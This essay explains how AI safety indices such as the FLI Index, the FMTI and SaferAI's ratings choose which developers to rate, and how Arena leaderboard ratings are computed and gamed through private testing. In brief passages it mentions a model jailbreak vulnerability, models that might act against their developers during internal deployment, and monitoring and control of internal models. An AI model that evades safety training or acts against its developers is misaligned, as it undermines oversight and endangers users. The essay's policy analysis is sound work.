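# How AI safety indices choose which developers to rate

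## What a safety index is and whom the main ones rate

A safety index is a published comparison that scores several AI developers on their safety practices using one set of criteria. Safety practices are what a company does and discloses about the dangers of its models, such as testing them before release for the ability to help with cyberattacks, or giving employees a protected channel for reporting concerns. A benchmark instead scores a single model on a fixed set of questions or tasks, and its results can be part of the evidence in an index. The developers rated in one edition of an index are its roster, and any rule or reason that decides whether a developer is included is an inclusion criterion.

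Nonprofits and university researchers publish most of these comparisons. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (the FLI Index), whose fourth edition came out in July 2026. A Stanford-led group produces the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which scores how much developers disclose about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is its third edition. A company could in principle score well on the FMTI by being frank about poor precautions, but many of its 100 indicators concern risk evaluations, safeguards and incident reports. Among indices with a comparable history, it is the most similar to the FLI Index.

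Other publishers rate something narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will identify and manage severe risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to twelve frameworks. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write one of them, from the Emirati company G42. The analyst Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch, a website that rates leading companies on their work to avert catastrophic risks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps the Seoul Tracker, which follows the companies that promised to publish a safety framework when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research nonprofit METR, covers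 the same twelve frameworks as SaferAI's study but describes their contents without scoring them, so it falls outside the definition.

### Who reads an index

Wan and colleagues hope to reach policymakers, journalists, business clients, consumers and investors. Stelling and colleagues have similar readers in mind and describe how each might use the scores: a regulator can check whether a framework meets a legal requirement, an investor can judge exposure to AI-related risk, and a campaign group can identify where voluntary action has failed. They also cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. According to Wan and colleagues, the first FMTI, from 2023, influenced the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, and the second led companies to set up internal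 procedures for preparing transparency reports.

News coverage tends to present the results as a ranking or a count. The press coverage listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) includes a TIME article headlined "Which AI Companies Are the Safest—and Least Safe?" The panel had graded six companies, so the least safe company in the article was the lowest of those six. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) counted three failing grades in the July 2026 edition, "one company each from the U.S., China and Europe." Publishers can also encourage this kind of reading. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, FLI's press release for its third edition, called the rated firms "the eight major AI companies globally". The eight did not include Amazon or Microsoft, and seven months later FLI was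 rating nine companies.

### Why the roster comes before the grades

FLI selects indicators, selects companies, collects evidence and then passes that evidence to a panel for grading. The FMTI team follows the same order and adds a final step in which companies can clarify their practices. Both select companies before collecting evidence partly to limit the work, because nearly all the evidence is specific to a company. For the July 2026 edition, FLI consulted a leaderboard of model capability on April 11, emailed its survey to companies on April 20, and stopped collecting evidence and sent it to the panel on June 3. A company added in late May would have had about a week to answer the survey's 35 questions.

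Each company added to an index means more work for its researchers. SaferAI's researchers applied 65 criteria to twelve companies, making 780 judgements, and wrote more than 100,000 words to justify them. A thirteenth company would have required 65 more judgements and another check for consistency with the other twelve. The 2025 FMTI took its team a year.

Settling the list of companies before grading also prevents a publisher from changing the picture of the industry by adding a weak company or dropping a strong one after seeing the grades. Nothing suggests that any of these publishers has done this. An early list, however, starts to go out of date immediately. For example, DeepSeek released its V4 model after FLI had finished selecting companies for the July 2026 edition.

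FLI describes its reviewers as independent, and they alone assign the grades. But they begin work after FLI has chosen the companies, so their independence doesn't guarantee that the selection was independent.

### How the FLI Index turns evidence into a grade

The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains. An indicator is a topic on which FLI gathers evidence about every company, such as outside testing before release or the quality of a whistleblowing policy. The domains are Risk Assessment (six indicators), Current Harms (nine), Safety Frameworks (four), Existential Safety (four), Governance and Accountability (four) and Information Sharing (ten). FLI's staff compile the evidence from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and the survey, and arrange it in grading sheets.

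Seven experts from universities and nonprofits then read the sheets. Each reviewer covers the domains that fit his or her expertise and gives every company one letter grade per domain. The indicators carry no fixed weights, so one reviewer may rest a Risk Assessment grade mostly on outside testing and another on the company's own tests. FLI converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F, and takes two averages:

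- domain score = the mean of all reviewers' grades for that company in that domain
- overall score = the mean of the company's six domain scores

The second average weights all domains equally, so the four Existential Safety indicators together count for as much as the ten Information Sharing indicators. The index then converts the overall score back to a letter, using the published value for each grade as its minimum. In July 2026, OpenAI scored 2.28 and received a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. The December edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had given the company 2.31 and a C+, so the drop of one grade step reflects a change of 0.03 points.

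FLI instructs its reviewers to grade companies against absolute standards and not to rank them against one another. If reviewers manage this, adding a company does not change the others' grades. Reviewers who read nine sheets side by side may still compare them, and outsiders cannot check because FLI keeps individual grades confidential. Ranks, averages and counts of failing companies, however, depend directly on which companies are on the list.

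### Frontier, flagship and open-weight

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model can leave the frontier without getting any worse. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite measure of capability, and described the frontier as having changed hands "again". An index of frontier developers therefore needs a way to handle companies that fall behind. The FMTI has less of this problem because it rates developers of foundation models, a broader class of large models that can serve many purposes. It can therefore include Midjourney, which makes image generators.

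A flagship model is the one model that represents a company in an index. Large developers offer many models at once, so the answer to a question such as how much computation went into training depends on the model. The FMTI team asks such questions about the flagship, and FLI likewise focuses its Risk Assessment domain on companies' current flagship models.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Stanford CRFM's web page for the FMTI, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), classes five of the 13 rated companies as open-weight developers (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta) and the other eight as closed-weight. Mistral, a French company well known for its open-weight releases, is among the eight because the classification is based only on each company's flagship model.

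### The current rosters

The July 2026 FLI Index and the December 2025 FMTI were still the latest editions in autumn 2026. FLI publishes twice a year but had not yet issued a Winter 2026 edition. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from October, still treated the 2025 FMTI scores as current.

| Index | Companies rated | Main reason for inclusion |
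|---|---|---|
| FLI Index (July 2026) | 9: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Has deployed the most capable models, now or in the past, and still invests in new ones; at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia |
| FMTI (December 2025) | 13: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer, xAI | Is a major developer of foundation models |
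| SaferAI's framework ratings (as in Stelling and colleagues) | 12: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | Published a safety framework after the Seoul summit |
| AI Lab Watch (last updated September 15, 2025) | Leading developers, among them Google DeepMind and Meta | Is a leading AI company |
| Seoul Tracker (the Midas Project) | Signatories of the Seoul commitments, including all twelve in SaferAI's study | Signed the commitments, with or without publishing a framework |

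The first three rosters have 34 entries in total, covering 20 companies if Google and Google DeepMind count as one company and Alibaba and Alibaba Cloud as another. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI appear on all three rosters, and all five also signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are on the FLI and FMTI rosters, and Amazon is on the FMTI and SaferAI rosters.

The other eleven, more than half of the total, appear on only one roster. Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, is on FLI's. AI21 Labs, IBM, Midjourney and Writer are on the FMTI's, and Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA are on SaferAI's. As a result, a different company comes last in each index: Mistral in FLI's, Cohere in SaferAI's, and xAI and Midjourney, tied, in the FMTI.

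SaferAI rates companies' frameworks, so a company that breaks the Seoul promise to publish one is left off its list. Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. SaferAI scores none of the six, while Cohere, which kept its promise, ranks last with 8 percent. The Seoul Tracker selects companies by whether they signed, so it counts a missing framework against them. FLI rates Mistral and Z.ai whether or not they have a framework, and its reviewers can lower a company's grade for lacking one.

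These publishers sometimes disagree about companies they all rate. SaferAI gives Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, whereas AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20. FLI also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues say the results differ because they score only the commitments written in a framework, and Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm might occur, while the other two publishers also count things such as published safety research.

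The Future of Life Institute (FLI) roster in the table has grown with every edition. It had six companies in December 2024. *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) added DeepSeek as the seventh in July 2025, and later editions added Alibaba Cloud as the eighth in December 2025 and Mistral as the ninth in July 2026.

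## Deciding what kind of organisation can be rated

The rosters described so far list companies, but a score can describe a company's conduct, one of its models or a document it has published. A publisher must first decide which of these to rate, because the choice determines who can be eligible and what a score is evidence of. SaferAI, for example, scores the commitments in a company's framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a summary of how a developer tested a model), although xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A score for the framework alone cannot reflect this omission.

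### Companies, models and documents

Models are the simplest thing to rate. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026) gives preliminary grades for 17 models on four criteria, including respect for human rights and historical accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 has 81 points and an A, while its Claude Opus 4.6 has 79 points and a B. A reader who wants a grade for Anthropic would have to pick one of these or average them. Rating models also leaves out features of the organisation, such as a whistleblowing policy or a board that can stop a release.

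A developer's documents can overlap and go out of date. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, but the researchers kept to the first because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic then released version 3 of the policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so SaferAI's score of 34 percent applies to a policy that has been replaced. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse version 3's retreat from the company's commitments to pause.

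FLI and the FMTI team rate companies but take part of their evidence from each company's flagship model. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the second edition of the FMTI, let each company name its own flagship. The team asked companies to consider the resources spent on a model, its capabilities and its effect on society. They warned that a company could name its most transparent model to raise its score, and said they knew too little about the companies' operations to check. According to Stanford CRFM, the team changed the indicators for the 2025 edition to cover more of what companies do as organisations.

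### Companies only

Bommasani and colleagues considered only companies that develop prominent foundation models. They deliberately excluded the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that makes the OLMo models, and EleutherAI, a research group that makes the Pythia models, citing consistency with the 2023 edition. They acknowledge that both organisations are often leaders in transparency and publish detailed information about their data, evaluations and development process.

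There is a reasonable case for the rule. Companies told the researchers that they withheld information because of legal exposure and trade secrets, so a nonprofit with no product to protect may find disclosure easier. The index is also meant partly to inform customers and investors, who have more influence over companies than over nonprofits.

But the researchers also use their results to show what is feasible. They argue that if one developer discloses something, others can follow, and the excluded nonprofits could have supplied more examples. On four indicators about training data (who created it, its copyright status, its licences and the personal information in it), only one entry on the 2024 roster scored any points.

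That entry was BigCode/Hugging Face/ServiceNow, which fits the rule awkwardly because BigCode is an open scientific collaboration supported by the other two, which are companies. Bommasani and colleagues treated all three as a single developer because together they had made the StarCoder model. The joint entry scored 85 out of 100, the highest in the index.

The 2023 edition had instead rated Hugging Face together with BigScience, for the model BLOOMZ. The 2024 edition reports a 32-point gain from that group to the one it rated, although the two groups shared only Hugging Face and were rated for different models.

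### A laboratory without a product

For the July 2025 edition of its AI safety index, the Future of Life Institute chose companies that had deployed models with competitive results on public benchmarks. It therefore excluded companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) but had not yet deployed a frontier model, and gave Safe Superintelligence Inc. as an example. The July 2026 edition still requires that a company deploys highly capable models or has done so in the past.

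The objection to this rule is that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. Employees may use it for harmful ends, outsiders may steal it, or it may act against its developers' intentions while running on their own computers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself takes this kind of risk seriously. The July 2025 edition of its index had an indicator for monitoring and control of models in internal use, and its survey included three questions about internal deployments. A year later, FLI advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. California's frontier AI law, SB-53, also requires large developers to cover internal deployments in their published frameworks.

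Events in 2026 strengthened the objection. Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working programs to exploit them. FLI lists it among the systems that their developers judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, a successor with safeguards. A laboratory that built a comparable system and kept it in-house would not meet FLI's deployment requirement.

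The main argument for excluding laboratories that have not released a model is that there is too little evidence to rate them. FLI looks for indicators with enough public information, and these laboratories have no model cards or results on outside benchmarks. In the July 2025 edition of its index, 14 of the 33 indicators were in the Risk Assessment and Current Harms domains, and these mostly concerned released models and products.

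Another 13 indicators, however, were in the Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability domains. A company can publish a framework, protect whistleblowers and explain how it would control an advanced system without selling anything. These three domains make up half of the overall score because FLI weights all six equally. FLI could have graded Safe Superintelligence on them and left the other three blank, but the company would then have had no overall score comparable with those of other companies.

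Deciding which companies to leave out is harder. Outsiders cannot reliably measure the capability of a company's models if it releases nothing. If the ambition to build artificial general intelligence were enough to qualify, FLI would have to consider every start-up that claims to have it. Deployment is a practical test, but it selects for companies with products, so a laboratory's absence from the list is not evidence that its work is safe.

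### Which part of a corporate group

Some developers are part of a larger company, and publishers differ on which level to rate. FLI rates Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, while the FMTI team rates Google. FLI's evidence also concerns the parent company. In July 2025, FLI recommended better coordination between DeepMind's safety team and Google's policy team, which DeepMind cannot achieve alone because it doesn't control Google's lobbying. The wrongful-death lawsuits over chatbots that FLI cites in its July 2026 edition also name Google. FLI's grade is therefore not only a judgement on DeepMind's researchers.

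The same question arises with Alibaba, which the FMTI team rates, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) rates Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud-computing business. FLI nevertheless credits Alibaba Cloud with a two-layer safety strategy, with one layer run by the team behind the Qwen models and the other by "the Alibaba security team".

The right unit to rate can also change when a company gets a new owner. xAI has become part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), a news report on FLI's July edition, calls the rated company "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)", while FLI's report keeps the name xAI. The choice of unit could affect the grade, because the July edition added an indicator on the military use of AI. Any military AI work elsewhere in SpaceX would count if FLI rated the whole group, but not if it rated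 only the former xAI.

Rating a whole corporate group takes in decisions that a parent company makes for its laboratory, but it can also penalise the laboratory for things its staff cannot change. Rating the laboratory alone avoids this problem but can miss the parent company's decisions. Neither approach is clearly better for every indicator, because the whole group usually handles lobbying, while the laboratory may do its own testing before release. A publisher that uses both approaches should say which organisation each indicator covers.

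### Rosters built from promises and documents

Other publishers take their list of companies from an outside event. Before the AI Safety Summit of 2023, the UK government published 42 recommended practices for frontier AI companies, and at its request six companies released their safety policies on the same day. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, a study from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the six policies with the 42 practices. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing to. Anthropic scored 82 percent, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75, OpenAI 74, Amazon 58 and Meta 48.

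One group of practices concerned responsible capability scaling, or setting out in advance what precautions a company will take as its models become more capable. Only Anthropic had published a policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost points because their policies were still in preparation, and Microsoft because it only referred to OpenAI's unfinished one. The missing policies lowered the scores because all six companies were already on the roster.

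Policies of this kind later became known as safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues included a company in their sample of twelve Seoul signatories only if it had published one. Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall under four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. One criterion is whether a framework defines the maximum risk the company will accept for each kind of danger.

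The researchers scored each criterion from 0 percent, for a framework that does not mention it, to 100 percent. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and the four dimensions equally. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent, and no company reached 50 percent in any dimension. A framework that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach 51 percent.

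This sample is flawed because inclusion depends on the conduct the researchers want to measure. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, named NVIDIA among seven signatories that had not published a framework. NVIDIA then published one, entered SaferAI's sample and scored 16 percent, tied for eighth place out of twelve. Mistral, also among the seven, did not publish one and so received no score. A company that cared only about this ranking would do better to publish nothing than to publish a poor framework.

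The study scores documents, so it had a reason to leave out Mistral, which had no framework to score. A zero for Mistral would have recorded a missing document, which is different from the weak document behind Cohere's 8 percent. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all public material, including system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for narrowing the scope to frameworks. A framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish more, which could give them an advantage. Model cards also vary in detail, even between models from the same company.

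This defence works for comparisons among the twelve frameworks, but not for claims about the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues call 18 percent "the current industry median". If the six signatories that had published no framework were scored zero, the median would fall to 13.5 percent. Adding zeros for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework, would lower it to 10.5 percent.

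A company with no public framework may still have one. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, whereas companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give theirs to the EU AI Office. The Office could therefore hold a framework that no index can score.

### Signatories without a framework

Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and four more joined later, according to METR. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. That month's version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six companies without one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, and Stelling and colleagues name the same six. The other two are IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts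 neither among the twelve, so even a list of published frameworks depends on a judgement about which documents qualify.

FLI's July 2026 edition updates the list for Mistral and Zhipu AI, the only two of the six that it rates. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, still had no published framework, a year after FLI told it to publish the one it had promised in Seoul. FLI advised Mistral to publish "a full safety framework", which leaves open whether Mistral had published something shorter.

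The Seoul Tracker avoids SaferAI's problem because it follows every signatory, but a company can stay off it by not signing. The table shows how six developers fare under three ways of choosing companies.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments (followed by the Seoul Tracker) | Published a framework | SaferAI score | FLI grade for Safety Frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Yes | 16% | D |
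| Cohere | Yes | Yes | 8% | Not rated |
| Mistral | Yes | Not a full one | Not scored | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Not scored | D- |
| Alibaba | No | No | Not scored | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not scored | F |

Only FLI's method produces a grade for Alibaba and DeepSeek, because it chooses companies mainly by their models. Its Information Sharing domain also has an indicator for the Seoul commitments, so reviewers can lower a company's grade for never having signed them. But FLI's grades for missing frameworks are harder to interpret than SaferAI's scores. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- without having published a framework, and DeepSeek received an F. FLI explains that all three ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

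## Choosing companies by how capable their models are

The argument for choosing companies by capability is that more capable models can do more harm. The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic's Mythos as an example in the July 2026 edition of its index. It says Mythos can exploit software vulnerabilities without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run, and calls this ability unprecedented. This implies that companies with weaker models could not have created the same danger.

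Leading companies also face new dangers first. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute argued that these companies are closest to the point where models may become hard to control, so their safeguards, or lack of them, matter most. An index that can rate only eight or nine companies has good reason to start with them.

The objection is that risk also depends on a model's safeguards, who can access it and what people do with it. FLI partly concedes this in its December edition, acknowledging that capability alone does not determine the level of risk and listing geopolitical competition and companies' safety priorities among the other influences.

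The Future of Life Institute's own findings strengthen the objection. In July 2025, the institute told DeepSeek to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability", meaning users could easily get its model to ignore its safety training. A criminal might get more help from a model like that than from a stronger one that refuses. Access also matters. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, but a similar order would do little about an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Plaintiffs in wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and Google also allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm, which a chatbot could do without running on a frontier model.

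A defender of the capability rule can answer that the index is supposed to measure safeguards. If FLI picked companies because their safeguards looked weak, it would be judging them before the reviewers did, and low grades would be no surprise. Choosing companies by capability lets FLI examine them without prejudging the result.

This answer works for safeguards but not for access or use. FLI could count users, or check whether a company releases its weights, without first judging how well the company manages risk. A company with the fifteenth-best model and a very popular chatbot may deserve scrutiny more than one with the ninth-best model and few users.

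### FLI's rule, edition by edition

In July 2025, FLI said it had selected companies by "flagship model performance". It did not name a benchmark, a minimum score or a date, so outsiders could not check which companies had narrowly missed. It also gave DeepSeek's efficient training methods and growing influence in China as reasons for adding the company, but neither measures how well a model performs.

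The December 2025 edition was much more specific about how it chose companies. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took the ten best-performing language models on October 8, 2025, from Arena (then called LMArena, and earlier Chatbot Arena), a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Seven companies qualified: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. FLI kept Meta as an exception.

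For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose companies based on Arena's April 11 rankings, continued investment in frontier models, and regional representation. Arena's staff also gave FLI historical rankings so that it could see how long each company had stayed near the top. Using this history makes it less likely that one well-timed release determines whether a company is included.

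| Edition | Evidence of capability | Date of the evidence | Cut-off | Other considerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Flagship models' results on public benchmarks | Not stated | Not stated | Global representation; DeepSeek's efficiency and influence |
| December 2025 | LMArena's "leaderboard overview" | October 8, 2025 | Top ten models | Past frontier models and continued investment |
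| July 2026 | Arena's current and historical rankings | April 11, 2026 | Top ten, mentioned only to explain why DeepSeek stayed | Continued investment; region |

The July 2026 rule uses more evidence than December's, but it is harder to apply. FLI does not say how much investment is enough, how long a company must have been near the top, or which consideration decided each company's inclusion, so someone with the same data could reasonably produce a different list.

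### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or for a tie. The site then reveals the names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official rankings.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask users to choose between two answers because different people would use a scoring scale differently. They found that users' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. 77 percent of the conversations were in English and 5 percent in Chinese, so a model that did especially well in Chinese would have gained little from it.

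The share of votes a model wins is not a fair measure, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a strength, ξ, and relates the strengths of models A and B to the chance that a voter prefers A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξB − ξA))

If two models have equal strengths, each has a 50 percent chance of winning a vote. Only the difference between strengths matters, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. They find the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, so the calculation gives each vote on those pairs less weight.

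Arena publishes the strengths as points, much like the Elo ratings in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The documentation for *Arena-Rank*, the open-source software that calculates LMArena's rankings, includes sample ratings that show how close the ratings of models from different companies can be. These samples are not the official leaderboard.

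| Model | Company | Rating | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (0528) | DeepSeek | 1074.48 | 1067.19 to 1081.78 |
| Grok 3 preview | xAI | 1071.28 | 1063.70 to 1078.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (experimental) | Meta | 1067.21 | 1059.38 to 1075.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 1061.26 | 1055.31 to 1067.22 |

DeepSeek's model is 13.22 points ahead of Google's, so the chance that a voter prefers DeepSeek's answer is 1 / (1 + 10^(−13.22/400)), or about 52 percent. Even a 100-point lead would mean winning only 64 percent of the votes.

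A confidence interval is the range in which a model's true rating probably lies, given how many votes it has received. All four intervals in the table overlap, though DeepSeek's and Google's overlap by only 0.03 points, so more votes could change the order.

LMArena now reports this uncertainty as a rank spread, next to a raw rank based only on the scores. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. LMArena used to publish only the best possible rank, which favoured new models because they had few votes and wide intervals.

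Voters may also prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced style control to correct for this. It adds the two answers' length and their use of headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry calculation, which estimates the effect of style separately from the models' strengths. This can change which models lead even though the votes are the same. With style control on difficult prompts, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with an OpenAI model, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

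### What "top ten" leaves open

FLI's December rule counts models, so one company can hold several of the top ten places. If FLI had taken the top ten companies instead, it would have selected ten rather than seven, and Meta might have qualified without an exception.

Ten models could come from seven companies, but that leaves only three places for a company's second or third model. An example that LMArena published around that time or later has four models in contention for first place, three from Anthropic and one from Google. If all four were in FLI's top ten, Anthropic's extra models took two of those three places, leaving at most one for a second model from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

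The list is easier to explain if FLI used ranks that allow ties. Several models can share tenth place when their intervals overlap, so a "top ten" can contain more than ten models. Whether ties are allowed matters most to companies near the cut-off. If the cut-off had fallen among the four models in the sample ratings, raw ranks would have separated companies whose models could not be reliably distinguished from the votes. With ties, all four could have qualified, but the length of the list would then have depended partly on how many votes Arena had collected.

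FLI links to an archived copy of the leaderboard but does not list the ten models or say which model placed eleventh. Anyone repeating the selection can also use Arena's public dataset, which contains the full history of its leaderboards with publication dates and categories. They would take the last rankings published by October 8, 2025, match the top ten models to their companies and check whether FLI's seven companies appear. This would be worth doing both with and without style control, because Arena keeps both versions for text, image interpretation, search and documents.

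FLI's description of its method also does not name a leaderboard category. Arena has separate rankings for tasks such as analysing documents, searching the web and generating images, and users can filter a ranking by subject or by prompts from experts. The default is "Overall". The general text ranking fits an index of general-purpose developers, but it measures which answers people like. Rankings for coding or for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) would be more relevant to the cyberattacks that make Mythos alarming. FLI could not have used Arena's agent ranking for the July edition, because that ranking only appeared in June 2026.

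Some of the most dangerous models never appear in these rankings. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that the site publishes results only for publicly available models. Mythos therefore could not count towards Anthropic's position in April 2026. Anthropic still qualified because it had other strong models, but a company that does not release its best model will look weaker than it is.

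The date FLI consults the leaderboard can matter as much as the category it uses. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that DeepSeek's V4 models joined the text ranking on April 23, 2026, twelve days after FLI consulted it. Mistral Medium 3.5 joined on June 4, the day after FLI stopped collecting evidence, so Mistral's position in April depended on older models. By contrast, LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max joined on September 8, 2025, a month before the December edition's cut-off date, and FLI then used Qwen3-Max as Alibaba Cloud's flagship model.

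Ratings for past dates can also change. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models, and it planned to add such votes back to March. It warned that scores might shift slightly, so a ranking for April 11 calculated today might differ from the one FLI saw. That is a good reason for FLI to have kept an archived copy.

### Private testing on Arena

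Companies can also influence their ratings through how they submit models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena comparisons from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and published a score only for the version they chose to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the vision leaderboard. Google had ten on the main site.

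This helps because every rating contains some luck. If a company tests several equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, it will tend to pick a lucky one, so the published score will on average be higher than if it had tested only one. The Bradley-Terry calculation does not correct for this, because it treats the score as if the company had submitted only one model.

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the advantage, but they report its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in their summary of the results and about 50 points for twenty in the main text.

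LMArena disputes the simulation because the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It puts the real advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The site keeps collecting votes after a release, so a lucky score should fall back towards the model's true strength. LMArena also argues that the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had overlapping confidence intervals and so differed only by noise. That is correct, but it does not refute Singh and colleagues, because a company can exploit noise by keeping the better of two scores.

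The two sides also disagree about whether the rules favour large companies. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that only some providers knew about, and found no academic laboratories using it. LMArena replies that it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many versions as the site can handle. The software developer Simon Willison objected that an early response from LMArena had skipped the most important point, that companies can test dozens of models and leave the weaker scores unpublished. LMArena later promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the site would label the released model's score provisional until the model had received another 2,000 votes.

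Private tests also give companies data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. LMArena accused the researchers of undercounting open models and put the open models' share at 40.9 percent. Most of the difference comes from how each side defines open models. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 percent, and including them raises the total to 38.6 percent.

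Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training a model on mixtures containing increasing shares of it. When Arena data made up 70 percent of the mixture, the share of comparisons the model won on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena responds that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show a gain on the real leaderboard. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its results closely track Arena's. The experiment makes an advantage plausible but does not establish how large it is with human voters.

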